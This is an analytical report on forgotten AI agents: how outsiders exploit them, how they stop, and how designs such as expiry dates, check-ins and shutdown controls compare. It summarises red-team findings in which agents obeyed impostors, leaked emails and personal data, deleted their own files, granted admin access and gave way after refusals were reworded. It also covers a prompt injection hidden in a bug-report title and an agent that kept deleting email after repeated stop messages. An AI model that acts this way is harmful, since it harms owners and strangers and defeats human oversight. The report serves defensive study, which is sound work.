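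Even after someone notices an incident, it goes on record only if the owner or somebody else discloses it. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert who suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that went undetected or undisclosed. At least one case besides Medicare was disclosed late. CTech relays a Reuters report that OpenAI agents took over a communally edited German wiki, and that company officials knew weeks before the story became public. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company's response that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour.

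Private owners have even less reason to speak up. Somebody who finds a forgotten agent in an old account can delete it in a minute, and writing about it would mean admitting to carelessness. The DN42 story reached the public through a member of the network that the agent had bothered, and the Matplotlib story through the man the agent had attacked. Of the three individual owners, only Albergotti, a technology news editor, published his own case under his own name.

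## Can outsiders use an agent its owner has forgotten?

Outsiders can use a forgotten agent in several ways, some of which require no break-in. The agent still responds to messages and has working access to email, files or databases, but nobody reads its logs. People outside the company could start about a quarter of the dormant agents in the Arrakis figures reported by Help Net Security.

The simplest way in is a control page that anyone can open. Krebs on Security (2026) reports a warning about misconfigured OpenClaw pages from Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester. A visitor could read every credential the agent uses and months of private messages, then act through the agent's accounts while appearing to be normal traffic. A quick search found hundreds of such pages. O'Reilly added that an intruder could also filter what the owner sees, though this would be unnecessary if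 the owner had forgotten the agent.

### Requests from strangers

An outsider may not need the control page, because some agents carry out requests from anyone. In *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, researchers made requests of agents they did not own. The agents Doug and Mira carried out most of them, including listing, creating and transferring files, even when a request had no clear purpose and did not benefit their owner.

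The agents disclosed more information when a request sounded routine or urgent. One researcher blamed Ash for a lost email and said he was short of time. Ash sent him a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine. The researchers also planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details in an email in a mailbox that Jarvis managed. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number but disclosed all three when a researcher asked for the whole email.

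Researchers who posed as the owner got further. Ash detected one impostor in a channel where they had already spoken, because the account's ID number had not changed. In a new private conversation, Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the false name. It then deleted its own memory and settings files and gave the impostor administrative access. In a later test, a researcher posing as the owner had Ash email a fabricated warning about a named man to its whole contact list, and recipients were asking about it within minutes.

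Another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt written rules that the researcher could later edit. Following those rules, Ash removed people from the Discord server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also passed the rules to another agent without being asked. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until Ash complied.

The agents generally went along with requests that looked like office work but refused ones that looked like attacks. One rejected every attempt to make it spread hidden instructions to other agents, including attempts that used instructions inside an image or fake messages claiming its safety settings were off. Ash would not forge the sender of an email, even when a researcher called it a harmless exercise. Jarvis refused to alter the stored emails it had already disclosed.

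In several cases, the owner limited the damage. Ash wiped its own email set-up to protect a stranger's secret, and its owner, Chris, reinstalled it by hand. When another researcher talked Ash into leaving its own server, Chris ended the matter with one message. Doug and Mira received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over the accounts of their owner, Andy. They asked Andy on Discord, and he replied that it was still him. Shapira and colleagues point out that this check was circular, since an impostor would have given the same answer. A forgotten agent that made the same check might get no answer.

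Shapira and colleagues trace these failures partly to how language models work. A model receives its owner's instructions, a stranger's message and the contents of a file as one stream of text, so a line naming the owner is just more text. Software outside the model can check an account's ID, but that helps only where the platform's IDs are reliable.

The researchers went against OpenClaw's security advice to keep untrusted people off an agent's chat channels. A personal agent that accepts messages only from its owner's account is much less exposed, although it still takes in text from strangers if it reads incoming email. Models released since February 2026 may resist better, but a forgotten agent may still be using an old one.

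### When a closed company's web domain lapses

An outsider can also become the apparent owner. When a company closes and stops renewing its web domain, anybody can register the domain and recreate the email addresses of former staff. The old emails do not come with it, but other services may treat the new holder as the former employee.

*Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw* (January 2025) describes how Ayrey, who runs Truffle Security, a firm that searches for leaked credentials, bought one such domain. He got into former employees' accounts on ChatGPT, Slack, Notion and Zoom, and in HR systems that held tax documents and Social Security numbers. According to SC Media, he discovered the problem when he tried to open new accounts with a domain he had bought and some services logged him into existing ones instead.

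When somebody clicks "Sign in with Google", the information Google sends to the service includes the person's email address and the company's domain. A service that checks only those two cannot distinguish the new holder of the domain from the old employee.

Ayrey found more than 100,000 domains of failed startups for sale. He guessed that each startup had ten employees and used ten services, which gives 10 million accounts. He also estimated that only half of startups use Google for email, which would cut the total to 5 million. SC Media applies that estimate to 116,000 failed startups, which gives 5.8 million accounts. Some of the accounts will have disappeared, because services may delete the data of customers who stop paying.

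Ayrey reported the problem to Google on 30 September 2024, and two days later Google marked it as something it would not fix. Google reopened the report on 19 December, ten days after a security conference had accepted his talk on the subject. It paid him $1,337 and told him it was working on a fix. It then decided none was necessary, according to SecurityWeek's *Google OAuth Flaw Leads to Account Takeover When Domain Ownership Changes*.

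Google and Ayrey disagree about a third piece of information, an identifier called "sub" that is unique to each Google account. Google says services should check it, since a recreated account would have a different one. Ayrey quotes an engineer at a large technology company who said that the identifier changed in about 0.04% of logins, which affected hundreds of that company's users in a week. Ayrey concludes that services cannot rely on it, and he asked Google for permanent identifiers for the user and the company's workspace. Google told SecurityWeek that it had no evidence of the identifier changing.

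Ayrey's claim that services cannot protect themselves seems too strong, because even if the engineer is right, a service could require further proof in those four logins out of 10,000. But this is the service's choice, and a former employee can't make the service do it.

Google has since updated its documentation to tell developers to identify users by "sub" and never by email address. It separately introduced sign-in data about how and when a user logs in, but this data would not show that a domain had changed hands. Google also recommends that companies delete their accounts with other services when they shut down. That would work, but a company that has forgotten its agents may well have forgotten other accounts, such as Slack.

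Ayrey tested accounts and does not report finding any agents in them. An agent in an inherited account would be easier to misuse than Ash was, because the new holder could change its instructions. Some information could leak even if nobody logged in, for example if an agent kept emailing a weekly report to a former employee whose address someone else had recreated. These risks arise only if the agent outlasts the company, which most agents probably don't.

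### Names that somebody else can register

Agents also depend on models, add-ons and files that belong to other people, and often find them by name. If the original holder gives up a name, somebody else may be able to register it.

Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, demonstrated this in *Model Namespace Reuse* with Hugging Face, where developers share models. A model's name there includes the name of the account that published it, and if the holder deletes the account, anyone can register the account name again. Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues still listed some models from deleted accounts. Saraf and Balassiano registered abandoned names, published their own models under them, and gained limited access to the cloud environments that ran those models. At Google, they could access only a single isolated container. They also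 found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

Neglect makes this worse. When a developer deletes a model, software that requests it gets an error until someone else claims the name. An attentive owner would notice the outage and switch to another model. A forgotten agent would keep failing, and might start working again with a stranger's model. If the developer had moved the model to a new account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face would redirect requests to the new account, so even an attentive owner would see no outage.

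Google now scans its catalogue daily and blocks models whose publishers have gone, but Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the wider risk remained. Owners can avoid it by specifying an exact version of a model or keeping a private copy, but they have to do so before abandoning the agent.

Abandoned storage creates a similar problem on a larger scale. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later, We Made The SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack Look* describes how the security firm registered about 150 abandoned names for "buckets", the online folders in Amazon's S3 storage service. Over two months, the buckets received more than 8 million requests for software updates, programs and virtual machine images. The requests came from computers around the world, including some on government and military networks and at banks and universities. The experiment cost a little over $400. Amazon's cloud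 division, AWS, then took over the buckets so that nobody else could use them.

The 8 million figure overstates the number of machines at risk, because forgotten software can send requests repeatedly. About 90 computers sending a request once a minute would reach that total in two months. The range of networks is better evidence of how widespread the problem was.

Since March 2026, AWS customers have been able to create buckets whose names stay reserved for them after deletion, according to AWS's *Migrate to Amazon S3 account regional namespaces*. The option is voluntary, and someone else can still claim the name of a deleted bucket in the older shared system. For buckets in that system, AWS says the safest approach is to keep them indefinitely, even if they are empty, but this advice only helps owners who remember they have them.

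Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in software made for agents. In *Context Matters*, they examined 238,180 "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent new abilities. Of these, 121, or about one in 2,000, pointed to seven abandoned GitHub repositories that somebody else could take over. Where download figures were available, the typical vulnerable skill had 25 downloads and the most popular had 2,032. The real number of vulnerable skills may be higher, because the researchers had to register accounts by hand and checked only repositories that at least five users had starred. They kept the account names reserved so that nobody could misuse them.

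According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a hijacked skill reaches existing users as a routine update and then acts inside their systems. A forgotten agent that never updates would escape the hijacking but keep any bad skill it already had. In one campaign, hosting platforms removed the malicious skills within 12 hours of a warning, but copies stayed on the machines of people who had installed them. Someone would have to read about the campaign and delete those copies.

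Agents often connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) studied 67,057 tool servers in six public directories. Some directories only link to servers hosted elsewhere and do not keep checking who controls the links, so an outsider can take over a deleted or renamed one. The new holder can influence an agent without writing malicious code, because each tool's description is part of the model's input and affects what it does. By default, the four desktop applications that Li and Gao tested require the user to confirm each use of a tool. An unattended agent would have to run with this setting off or stall.

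*Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers, which provide tools to agents, on the open internet in July 2026, and 41.6% of them disappeared within three days. Many were probably brief trials, but an agent connected to one may still have its old address. Of the 414 servers tested, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way of controlling access, though some may have had other protection.

### Ordinary weaknesses of unmaintained software

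Most of these weaknesses are older than AI agents. watchTowr describes bucket takeovers as a known type of bug. Holzbauer and colleagues note that skills repeat the problems of earlier app stores and software libraries, and they recommend the same defences, such as permanently retiring old names. A lapsed domain exposes a payroll account even if the company never had an agent. On this view, a forgotten agent is like any other old software that should have been switched off.

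This is largely right about how outsiders get in, but it leaves out what they can do afterwards. A forgotten script that copies invoices every midnight will do only that unless an outsider finds a flaw in it. An agent accepts requests in plain language, works out the steps, and carries them out with whatever access it has. Ash could list emails, delete files and write to its contacts, and the researchers did not need a separate flaw for each action.

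Security specialists call a program that uses its authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it a "confused deputy". Krebs on Security reports that the developers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, used an AI model to sort bug reports. An attacker hid an instruction in the title of a report, then exploited several other flaws, and OpenClaw was installed on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. This happened while Cline was being maintained.

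An agent's discretion can also protect it. Unlike a script, an agent can recognise and refuse a suspicious request, as Ash and Jarvis did several times. But a refusal helps only if the outsider gives up or somebody notices the attempt. If Ash had an even chance of refusing each attempt, and the attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time. The real attempts were not independent, since the researcher sometimes used Ash's reasons for refusing one request to improve the next. An owner who read the log after the first refusal could have blocked him, but nobody reads a forgotten agent's refusals, so an outsider can keep trying.

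## What makes a neglected agent stop?

Most neglected agents probably stop by accident, when the money runs out, a key expires, the provider retires the model or somebody wipes the computer. These events don't depend on whether anyone still wants the agent, so a useless agent can run for years and a useful one can stop overnight. A safeguard against neglect has to stop the agent when the owner does nothing, and the few working examples use a time limit.

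### Accidental stops

The simplest way for a neglected agent to stop is for its prepaid credit to run out, because the provider then refuses further requests to the model. How soon that happens depends on how many tokens the agent uses. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, and with OpenClaw's figures for half-hourly check-ins, $20 of credit would last about four days if each check-in carried the full conversation history, or 12 to 30 weeks if each one started a fresh session. Expensive agents therefore stop sooner on the same credit, although a cheap agent can do just as much harm.

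With automatic top-ups like Albergotti's, the owner is charged and the agent keeps running. Even a new bank card may not interrupt a subscription, because Visa and Mastercard run services that pass replacement card details to merchants. A monthly spending cap only pauses an agent. If it uses up its allowance on the 20th, it starts again on the 1st, and the owner never sees a bill above the cap.

Payments for the model and the machine can end at different times. The blogger's timer, for example, kept running after his subscription ended. If he had resubscribed for an unrelated reason, the agent would probably have resumed work within ten minutes.

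An expired key usually cuts one connection and leaves the rest of the agent running. Many services issue a short-lived access token together with a "refresh" token, which software can exchange for a new access token when the old one runs out. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen access token, but it doesn't stop a neglected agent, because the agent's software renews the token automatically. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that systems with no central authority to announce that a credential is no longer valid rely on credentials that expire quickly, which work poorly for long-running agents. Operators can solve that problem by automating the renewal, but then expiry won't stop an agent they have neglected.

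When a key expires, the result is hard to predict. A script will usually fail with an error, but an agent that loses the customer database and keeps its email account might go on answering customers from whatever is in its memory. If a system checks permissions only at the start of a task, an agent can finish a long job after somebody has withdrawn its access. The paper recommends that withdrawing access interrupt work already under way.

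OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all retire old models on dates they publish in advance. After that date, a request that names the old model returns an error, and the agent stops. Retirement is one of the more useful accidental stops because it affects cheap agents as well as expensive ones. But an agent will keep running, on a model its owner never picked, if the owner chose a model name that always refers to the newest version or if the platform automatically moves customers to a successor. If the new model is more persistent, as Gemini 3 Pro was in AI Village, an agent that had been stuck for months could start making progress again.

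Some agents don't depend on any single provider. An agent that rotates between models from different companies, as the Matplotlib agent did, could keep running after any one of those models is retired. If an agent runs a downloaded model on its owner's hardware, no provider can retire the model.

Switching off the machine works best for agents on staff computers. When IT wipes a departing employee's laptop, it also removes any agent on it. A restart is not enough, because a scheduler like OpenClaw's resumes its jobs afterwards. A hosted agent runs on somebody else's servers, so switching off its owner's computer doesn't stop it.

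### An expiry date that somebody has to renew

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, no more permissions than the purpose needs, and an expiry date after which it stops unless somebody renews it. They argue that an agent stores the instruction its owner gave but not the reason for it, so only a person can judge whether the reason still holds. They compare the register to a power of attorney, which gives a named person limited and revocable authority in writing, and to a sunset clause, which makes a law lapse unless the legislature renews it.

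Expiry dates suit neglected agents because nobody has to notice the neglect, whether it follows a resignation, a cancelled project or a user's boredom. But an agent that nobody registers has no expiry date, and the people most likely to forget an agent are probably also likely to forget to register it.

In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID system, a company can give an agent a bundle of permissions, called an access package, with an end date. According to Microsoft, the agent's sponsor gets a notice as the date approaches and can request an extension if the company's policy allows one. The request may trigger a new round of approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses that access on the end date.

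Doing nothing leads to the right result here, but there are gaps. The notice goes out only if the agent has a sponsor. The end date covers only the permissions in the package, and an agent can also inherit permissions from its "blueprint", the template used to create it. An agent can also request an access package for itself, and an approver designated by the company might grant it without having heard of the agent, for lack of a reason to refuse. An agent that has lost its access may also keep running with any access it has outside Microsoft's systems.

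### Renewal by reflex

Expiry dates fail mainly because people renew agents without thinking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. The paper is about approving agents' actions. Renewals are worse in one respect, because refusing one might break something, while approving it causes no immediate problem.

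A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose every agent expires quarterly and only expiry removes neglected agents. As in the accumulation example, 50 agents a month become neglected. A newly neglected agent reaches its first expiry date after a month and a half on average. At each expiry date, there is some chance that the person who gets the notice renews the agent by reflex, which gives it another three months.

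| Chance of a reflex renewal | Average time a neglected agent keeps running | Neglected agents at any one time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 months | 75 |
| 50% | 4.5 months | 225 |
| 80% | 13.5 months | 675 |
| 90% | 28.5 months | 1,425 |
| 95% | 58.5 months | 2,925 |

If managers renew neglected agents by reflex 95% of the time, the company ends up with more of them than the 2,500 it would have with no expiry dates and a 2% monthly clean-up. With an expiry period of T and a chance p of reflex renewal, a neglected agent keeps running for an average of T × (1/2 + p/(1 − p)). Shortening the period is sure to help only if p doesn't rise, and it probably would, because managers would get more notices. A manager with 40 agents on quarterly renewal already gets about three requests a week.

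The table also assumes that each renewal decision is independent of earlier ones. In practice, some people probably ignore every notice and others approve every one, so some agents would stop at the first renewal date and others would never stop.

One remedy is to require some knowledge of the agent for renewal. The owner could be asked to write its one-line purpose again without seeing the old one, since someone who can't say what an agent is for shouldn't renew it. Another is to test the reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests slipping known errors into an approval queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. A company could do the same with renewals by adding a dummy agent whose project has plainly ended and counting how many people renew it.

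Both remedies slow renewal, and staff who find that a nuisance can build their next agent somewhere without expiry dates. A company probably has to choose between some renewals made without thought and some agents missing from its register. I would keep one-click renewal for agents that only read data, and ask for the written purpose when an agent can send messages, spend money or change records.

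### Stopping agents that look inactive

A platform can look for signs that somebody still cares about an agent instead of asking its owner to renew it, but choosing which sign to use is difficult.

GitHub hosts software projects in "repositories" and can run jobs on a schedule. According to GitHub's *Disabling and enabling a workflow*, scheduled jobs in a public repository stop automatically after 60 days without activity there. In a copy of a public repository, scheduled jobs are off by default. GitHub leaves the file that defines a stopped job in place, so the owner can turn the job back on in a few clicks. GitHub's stated aim is to avoid unnecessary runs, which cost it money. A company that charges customers for each run has less reason to adopt such a rule.

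The rule can stop jobs that people want. A user of roam2github, which backs up notes from the app Roam, reported on GitHub that it ran "dutifully for 60 days" and then stopped. The tool saved the notes to a separate private repository, so the public one that held the schedule never changed. GitHub had sent an email, but the user missed it. Another participant in the thread suggested having the job write a small file to its own repository on each run. He said he had since given up Roam and no longer used his own backup tool.

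*How to prevent GitHub from suspending your cronjob based triggers*, by gautamkrishnar, offers an add-on that automates the workaround, keeping the schedule active in a repository where nobody is working. It helps people like the backup user, but it also means that a job can run indefinitely after its owner has forgotten it, because software now supplies the sign of activity.

Volunteers run bots that make routine edits on Wikipedia. Under the site's bot policy, as it stood in May 2024, a bot lost its authorisation if neither it nor its listed operator had made an edit or other logged action for two years. Editors first posted a week's notice on the bots' noticeboard and the operator's talk page, and the bot's earlier approvals then expired. The rule also improves security. Wikipedia hides approved bots' edits from the default list of recent changes, so an intruder who took over a dormant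 bot account could do damage with less chance of being seen.

Because Wikipedia's rule applied only when both the bot and its operator were inactive, a bot that edited every day kept its authorisation however long ago its operator had left. Wikipedia can perhaps tolerate that, since readers and other editors see what the bot does to the articles, but a company's internal agent may have nobody else watching its work.

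*Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page on an independent site that tracks Microsoft's documentation, describes an opt-in Microsoft policy that was in preview in November 2026. The policy notifies an agent's owners after the agent has been inactive for 60 days, disables the agent's identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455. Administrators can also name fallback recipients for the notice in case the owner has left.

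The 90-day limit could disable an agent that runs once a quarter, since quarters last 90 to 92 days. If nobody acted on the notice, the agent could be disabled a day or two before its next run. An agent that runs once a year would also miss its run, but somebody could still re-enable its identity, because Microsoft waits a full year between disabling and deleting. An orphaned agent that runs every half-hour never counts as inactive. A policy like this removes dormant agents, which is worthwhile because outsiders can use them, but it doesn't stop active ones.

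### Asking the owner

A check-in avoids that problem by requiring a response from a person, however active the agent is. In May, Microsoft (2026) told customers that companies could require sponsors or owners to confirm periodically that their agents were still needed, but that the process was manual and Microsoft planned to automate it. By November, Microsoft's documentation (*Microsoft Entra Agent ID*) described preview policies that include regular reconfirmation, notices, a grace period and enforcement.

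A personal agent could message its owner once a month to ask whether to continue, and pause if no answer came within a week. An owner who was ill or on holiday would come back to nothing worse than a paused agent.

The keepalive add-on suggests how a check-in could fail. Many personal agents read and answer their owner's email, so an agent could reply to a check-in sent to that inbox, perhaps as routinely as it answers a meeting invitation. To prevent this, the check-in would have to use a channel the agent can't reach, such as a prompt on the owner's phone.

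### Limits on spending and steps

A limit on resource consumption can stop a runaway agent sooner than a scheduled end date. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends hard limits on how fast an agent acts, how often it uses its tools and how much it consumes in total. It compares these limits to the circuit breakers that halt trading on financial markets, and acknowledges that the thresholds are difficult to choose.

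Step limits often apply to a single run, and a neglected agent starts a new run whenever its trigger fires. An agent limited to 50 steps a run could still take 2,400 steps a day if it ran every half-hour. A limit on total runs that only a person can reset would work better. If the limit were 1,500 runs and each message from the owner reset the count, the same agent would stop about a month after the owner's last message.

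Spending limits would have helped in the Codex and DN42 cases, but they would probably not have stopped the Medicare breach, which was cheap.

### A shutdown that reaches the sub-agents

An agent that starts other agents needs a shutdown mechanism that stops them all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends building this into the agent that hands out the work, so that shutting it down also sends a shutdown signal to every sub-agent it started. If the first agent crashes, though, it may never send the signal. As a backup, the paper recommends limiting how long each agent can run, which still works if the first agent is gone, and capping how many sub-agents can run at once and how many requests they can make.

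Microsoft's blueprints offer a way to stop many agents together. But according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, disabling a blueprint everywhere can break agents built from it in other organisations, so one company's clean-up could cause an outage at another.

Neither approach covers ordinary software that an agent has set up, such as Ash's two endless scripts or the Tuesday reminder. An administrator can also switch off only part of an agent. In Microsoft's system an agent can have both an identity and a user account, with separate access rights, so switching off one may leave the other working.

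Help Net Security suggests that whoever retires an agent should record when the company disabled its identity and when anything last acted under that identity. If the second time is later, part of the agent is still working.

### Handing the agent to a manager

Automatic transfer to a manager keeps an agent running under the manager's name. Microsoft describes it as a way to ensure that "there's always a human user accountable". But the manager may not learn of the transfer unless the company has set up notifications.

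The notifications also cover only some of the ways agents become neglected. Microsoft makes the sponsor tasks available only in workflows for people who change jobs or leave, so cancelling a project does not trigger them. Simform notes that the default sponsor of a new agent in Copilot Studio is the person who built it, so the sponsor is often the person whose departure leaves the agent neglected.

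Managers can accumulate many agents this way. Suppose a manager has ten staff members who each sponsor five agents, and two staff members leave each year. After three years she is responsible for 30 agents she didn't build. If she leaves, all 30 pass to her own manager, who knows even less about them.

Microsoft's ready-made query for finding agents whose owners have left has a similar bias. *AI Agents* recommends assigning a new owner but includes no step for asking whether anybody needs the agent. Adding a deadline to the transfer would force that check. For example, the agent could stop after 30 days unless the manager confirmed that she wanted it.

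### How the designs compare

| Design | Routes into neglect it covers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | All six, if jobs that agents schedule also carry a date | Reflex renewal; agents outside the register |
| Check-in with the owner | All six, on the same condition | Software answers for the owner; the owner is only away |
| Inactivity cut-off | Any route, but only once the agent goes quiet | Busy agents continue; seasonal ones stop |
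| Spending or step limit | Any route, but only if the agent uses a lot | Limits reset; cheap agents never reach them |
| Shutdown of sub-agents | None by itself; it extends another stop | A crashed parent sends no signal; scripts survive |
| Transfer to a manager | Builder leaves or changes teams | The manager doesn't know, or renews by reflex |

If a company closes, a register of expiry dates on its own server stops working when the server does, but a key with a built-in end date still expires. Personal users have no register, so they depend on the platform to set a default expiry date.

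An expiry date and a spending limit work well together. The limit can stop an expensive loop within hours, and the date eventually stops a cheap agent that never comes near the limit. Inactivity rules add less, since an agent with an expiry date will stop whether or not it is active.

### The cost of stopping the wrong agent

All of these designs will sometimes stop an agent that people rely on. In an example from Help Net Security, an agent keeps a customer's record up to date, and a separate renewal system reads that record every Monday. Nobody asked for the two to be connected or thinks of the agent as important, and somebody deletes it. Weeks later, the company sends the customer a renewal quote based on an out-of-date record.

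Nothing in this sequence produces an error, because the record still exists in the right format and the renewal system reads it as usual. The salespeople or customers who notice a wrong quote have no reason to connect it with an agent that somebody removed last month. The agent was still needed, though it could rightly have been on a list of neglected agents, since its owner may have left and nobody read its logs.

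In an invented example, a company has 1,000 wanted agents on quarterly renewal, which makes 4,000 renewals a year. If owners miss 2% of them, the company makes 80 wrongful stops a year. It also stops the 600 agents that become neglected each year in the accumulation example. The policy is then worth having if a wrongful stop does, on average, less than 7.5 times the harm that a neglected agent would have done. If a second person also received each warning and independently missed 2% of them, there would be fewer than two wrongful stops a year. Their misses may not be independent, though, because both people may be on holiday at the same time.

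IT departments sometimes switch off a system briefly to find out who uses it. That would not work for the agent that updates the customer record, because the first complaint might take weeks to arrive. The trial would have to last longer than the slowest process that uses the agent's output, which for some agents means a year. It is easier to make the systems that use the output check its age. A renewal system that refused any record older than two weeks would report the problem within three weeks of the agent's last update.

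Wrongful stops also do less damage if they are easy to reverse. GitHub leaves a stopped job in place, and Microsoft's inactivity policy waits a year before deleting an identity. However, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, sponsors can disable an agent but cannot re-enable it, so an owner or administrator has to undo a sponsor's mistake. An orphaned agent may have no owner, in which case only an administrator can re-enable it.

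Deleting an agent can also destroy the records needed to explain what it did. Help Net Security describes an agent that helped decide eligibility for a loan product for 18 months before a better model replaced it. Two years later, a lawyer asks why it turned down a customer. The company can answer only if it kept the model version, prompt, data and policy in use on the day of the decision, and routine clean-up tends to remove them.

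Sprinto, a compliance software company, disables the delete button for AI systems, so customers have to retire them through a formal process. That process can require the owner's sign-off and a decision about the data. If an orphaned agent needs sign-off, someone first has to find an owner who can give it.

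## When does an owner lose the ability to step in?

To stop an agent, its owner has to know that it exists, find where it runs, and have the access and authority to stop it. The stop command then has to work without breaking something else. If any of these conditions fails, the agent may keep running even though somebody is officially in charge of it.

Even if each of the six conditions held for 90% of agents, independently of the others, all six would hold for only 53%. In practice the conditions tend to fail together, because an employee who resigns takes her knowledge of the agent, its location and its password with her. More than 53% of agents would then meet all six conditions, but the rest would often fail several.

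An owner has lost the ability to step in when turning their attention back to the agent wouldn't be enough to let them intervene in time. Some losses are easier to reverse than others. A bill can remind an owner that an agent exists, and a manager can grant authority in one email, but a lost password to a rented server may be unrecoverable without the hosting company's help.

### Knowing about the agent and finding it

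Owners who neglect their agents usually lose knowledge of them first. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) covers a report by Palo Alto Networks, a cloud security vendor, in which 43% of organisations had found agents or automated workflows running without security approval or oversight in the past year. Only 9% could automatically discover and classify ungoverned AI activity across their cloud systems, so most of the others presumably rely on people to look for it.

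An owner who wrongly believes an agent is off is in a worse position than one who has forgotten it, because a reminder won't make them check. *$10 a day for a switch I thought I turned off*, a developer's blog post, describes a background job that called an AI model every hour. The developer had switched the job off in his own copy of the code, but the change never reached the live product, which was running an older version. The job kept costing about $10 a day until he noticed the bill.

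He then opened his copy and found the job switched off, as he remembered. His coding agents noticed that the live version didn't match his copy, and one command to the live version stopped the spending.

An agent is also harder to find if it acts under somebody else's name. In the Palo Alto Networks report, 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or personal access tokens. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 professionals in which 43% said their organisations used shared or generic service accounts for agents. Tracing a strange action to a shared account shows only that one of the account's users was responsible.

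### Access and authority

An owner can lose access to an agent without anyone deciding to remove it. For instance, the login codes for the agent's server may go to a former employee's phone. A company can usually override this within its own systems, but not on a server that a contractor rented with a personal card. It can still revoke the agent's keys to company data, which limits the harm while the agent keeps running.

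An administrator who is able to disable the sales team's agent may still hesitate, unsure whether they have the authority. If the agent is orphaned, there may be nobody to ask. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 15% of respondents were unsure who was responsible when an agent did something unintended. That question was about blame, but a company that can't answer it probably doesn't know who may stop the agent either.

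Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compares agents with older machines that people have had to stop in a hurry. Anyone may press the red button beside an escalator, without special knowledge. Perez, a law professor, contrasts this with an invented case in which an agent lets a connected oven overheat and the only person at home is a child, who can see the danger but has no account and so no way to act on it.

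Perez also argues that control over agents is divided among the developer, the company using the agent and the firm running the infrastructure, each of which can stop part of the system but not all of it. This seems too strong for a forgotten agent on a single server, since whoever controls the server can shut the agent down, though not any work it has already started elsewhere. The claim fits better when an agent hands work to other companies' agents.

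To test his ideas, Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal authority for deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, and mostly technical capacity for physical harms and agentic systems. The 80% figure is weak evidence about neglected agents, because the incidents involve many kinds of AI and all became public. The finding about technical capacity is more relevant, because it suggests that naming a responsible person won't be enough if that person has no working way to stop the agent.

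### A stop command that works

In February 2026, Summer Yue watched her agent misbehave but couldn't stop it from where she was. Yue is director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, according to Krebs on Security. In a post that Willison reproduces, she explained that she had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit what the model can process, and her instruction to wait was lost.

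The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. Yue sent it four messages from her phone, one asking what it was doing and three telling it to stop, but it kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini hosting it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't stop it "until I killed all the processes on the host". The agent apologized and promised not to do it again, but the promise gave little assurance because the agent had just lost an instruction.

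The story rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots, but it fits how agents work. The software may not deliver a chat message until the current run ends, and even then the rest of the conversation also influences what the model does. Ending the processes on the computer doesn't depend on the model.

If Yue had gone on holiday and left the agent running, it would have worked through the whole inbox. An owner who returns to a neglected agent after months is also likely to try the chat window first, and may not remember which computer the agent is running on.

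Perez also warns that a capable agent, unlike a train or a chemical reaction, may anticipate a stop mechanism and act to defeat it. But the lost instruction and the unread or ignored messages are enough to explain what happened in Yue's account.

Withdrawing an agent's access can also take time. Some organisations can revoke credentials immediately but need longer to end the agent's active session, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), which covers a report by the identity security company Delinea. In Delinea's survey, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended.

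Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* reports guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in August 2026 that stopping an agent's processes may not be enough. Emergency controls may also have to restrict its network access and cut the link to the infrastructure that runs its model. In the article's example, an agent has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent doesn't cancel the payment, but everyone could see a quiet dashboard and think the problem is over.

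### Stopping it without breaking something else

The risk of breaking something doesn't take away anyone's power to stop an agent, but it makes people reluctant to stop one. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the release that the operators are trying to prevent, so trained staff shut it down in a set order. Few agents are that dangerous to stop, but the person who knew what depended on a neglected agent may have left, whereas a plant's operators know the shutdown order.

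In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault, who runs agent services at the technology company Concentrix, recommends starting with an audit of the agent's last 60 days of activity. He also advises mapping who uses the agent and deactivating it before removing it. The audit is a sensible start but could miss a system that uses the agent only once a quarter.

Shared keys make it harder to stop a single agent, since revoking a key can disable everything else that uses it. Palo Alto Networks found that organisations took an average of 2.5 days to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials, keys and similar secrets. Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket recommends giving each agent its own key, mainly so that a company can tell which agent is running up charges. Separate keys also let a company cut off one agent without affecting the others.

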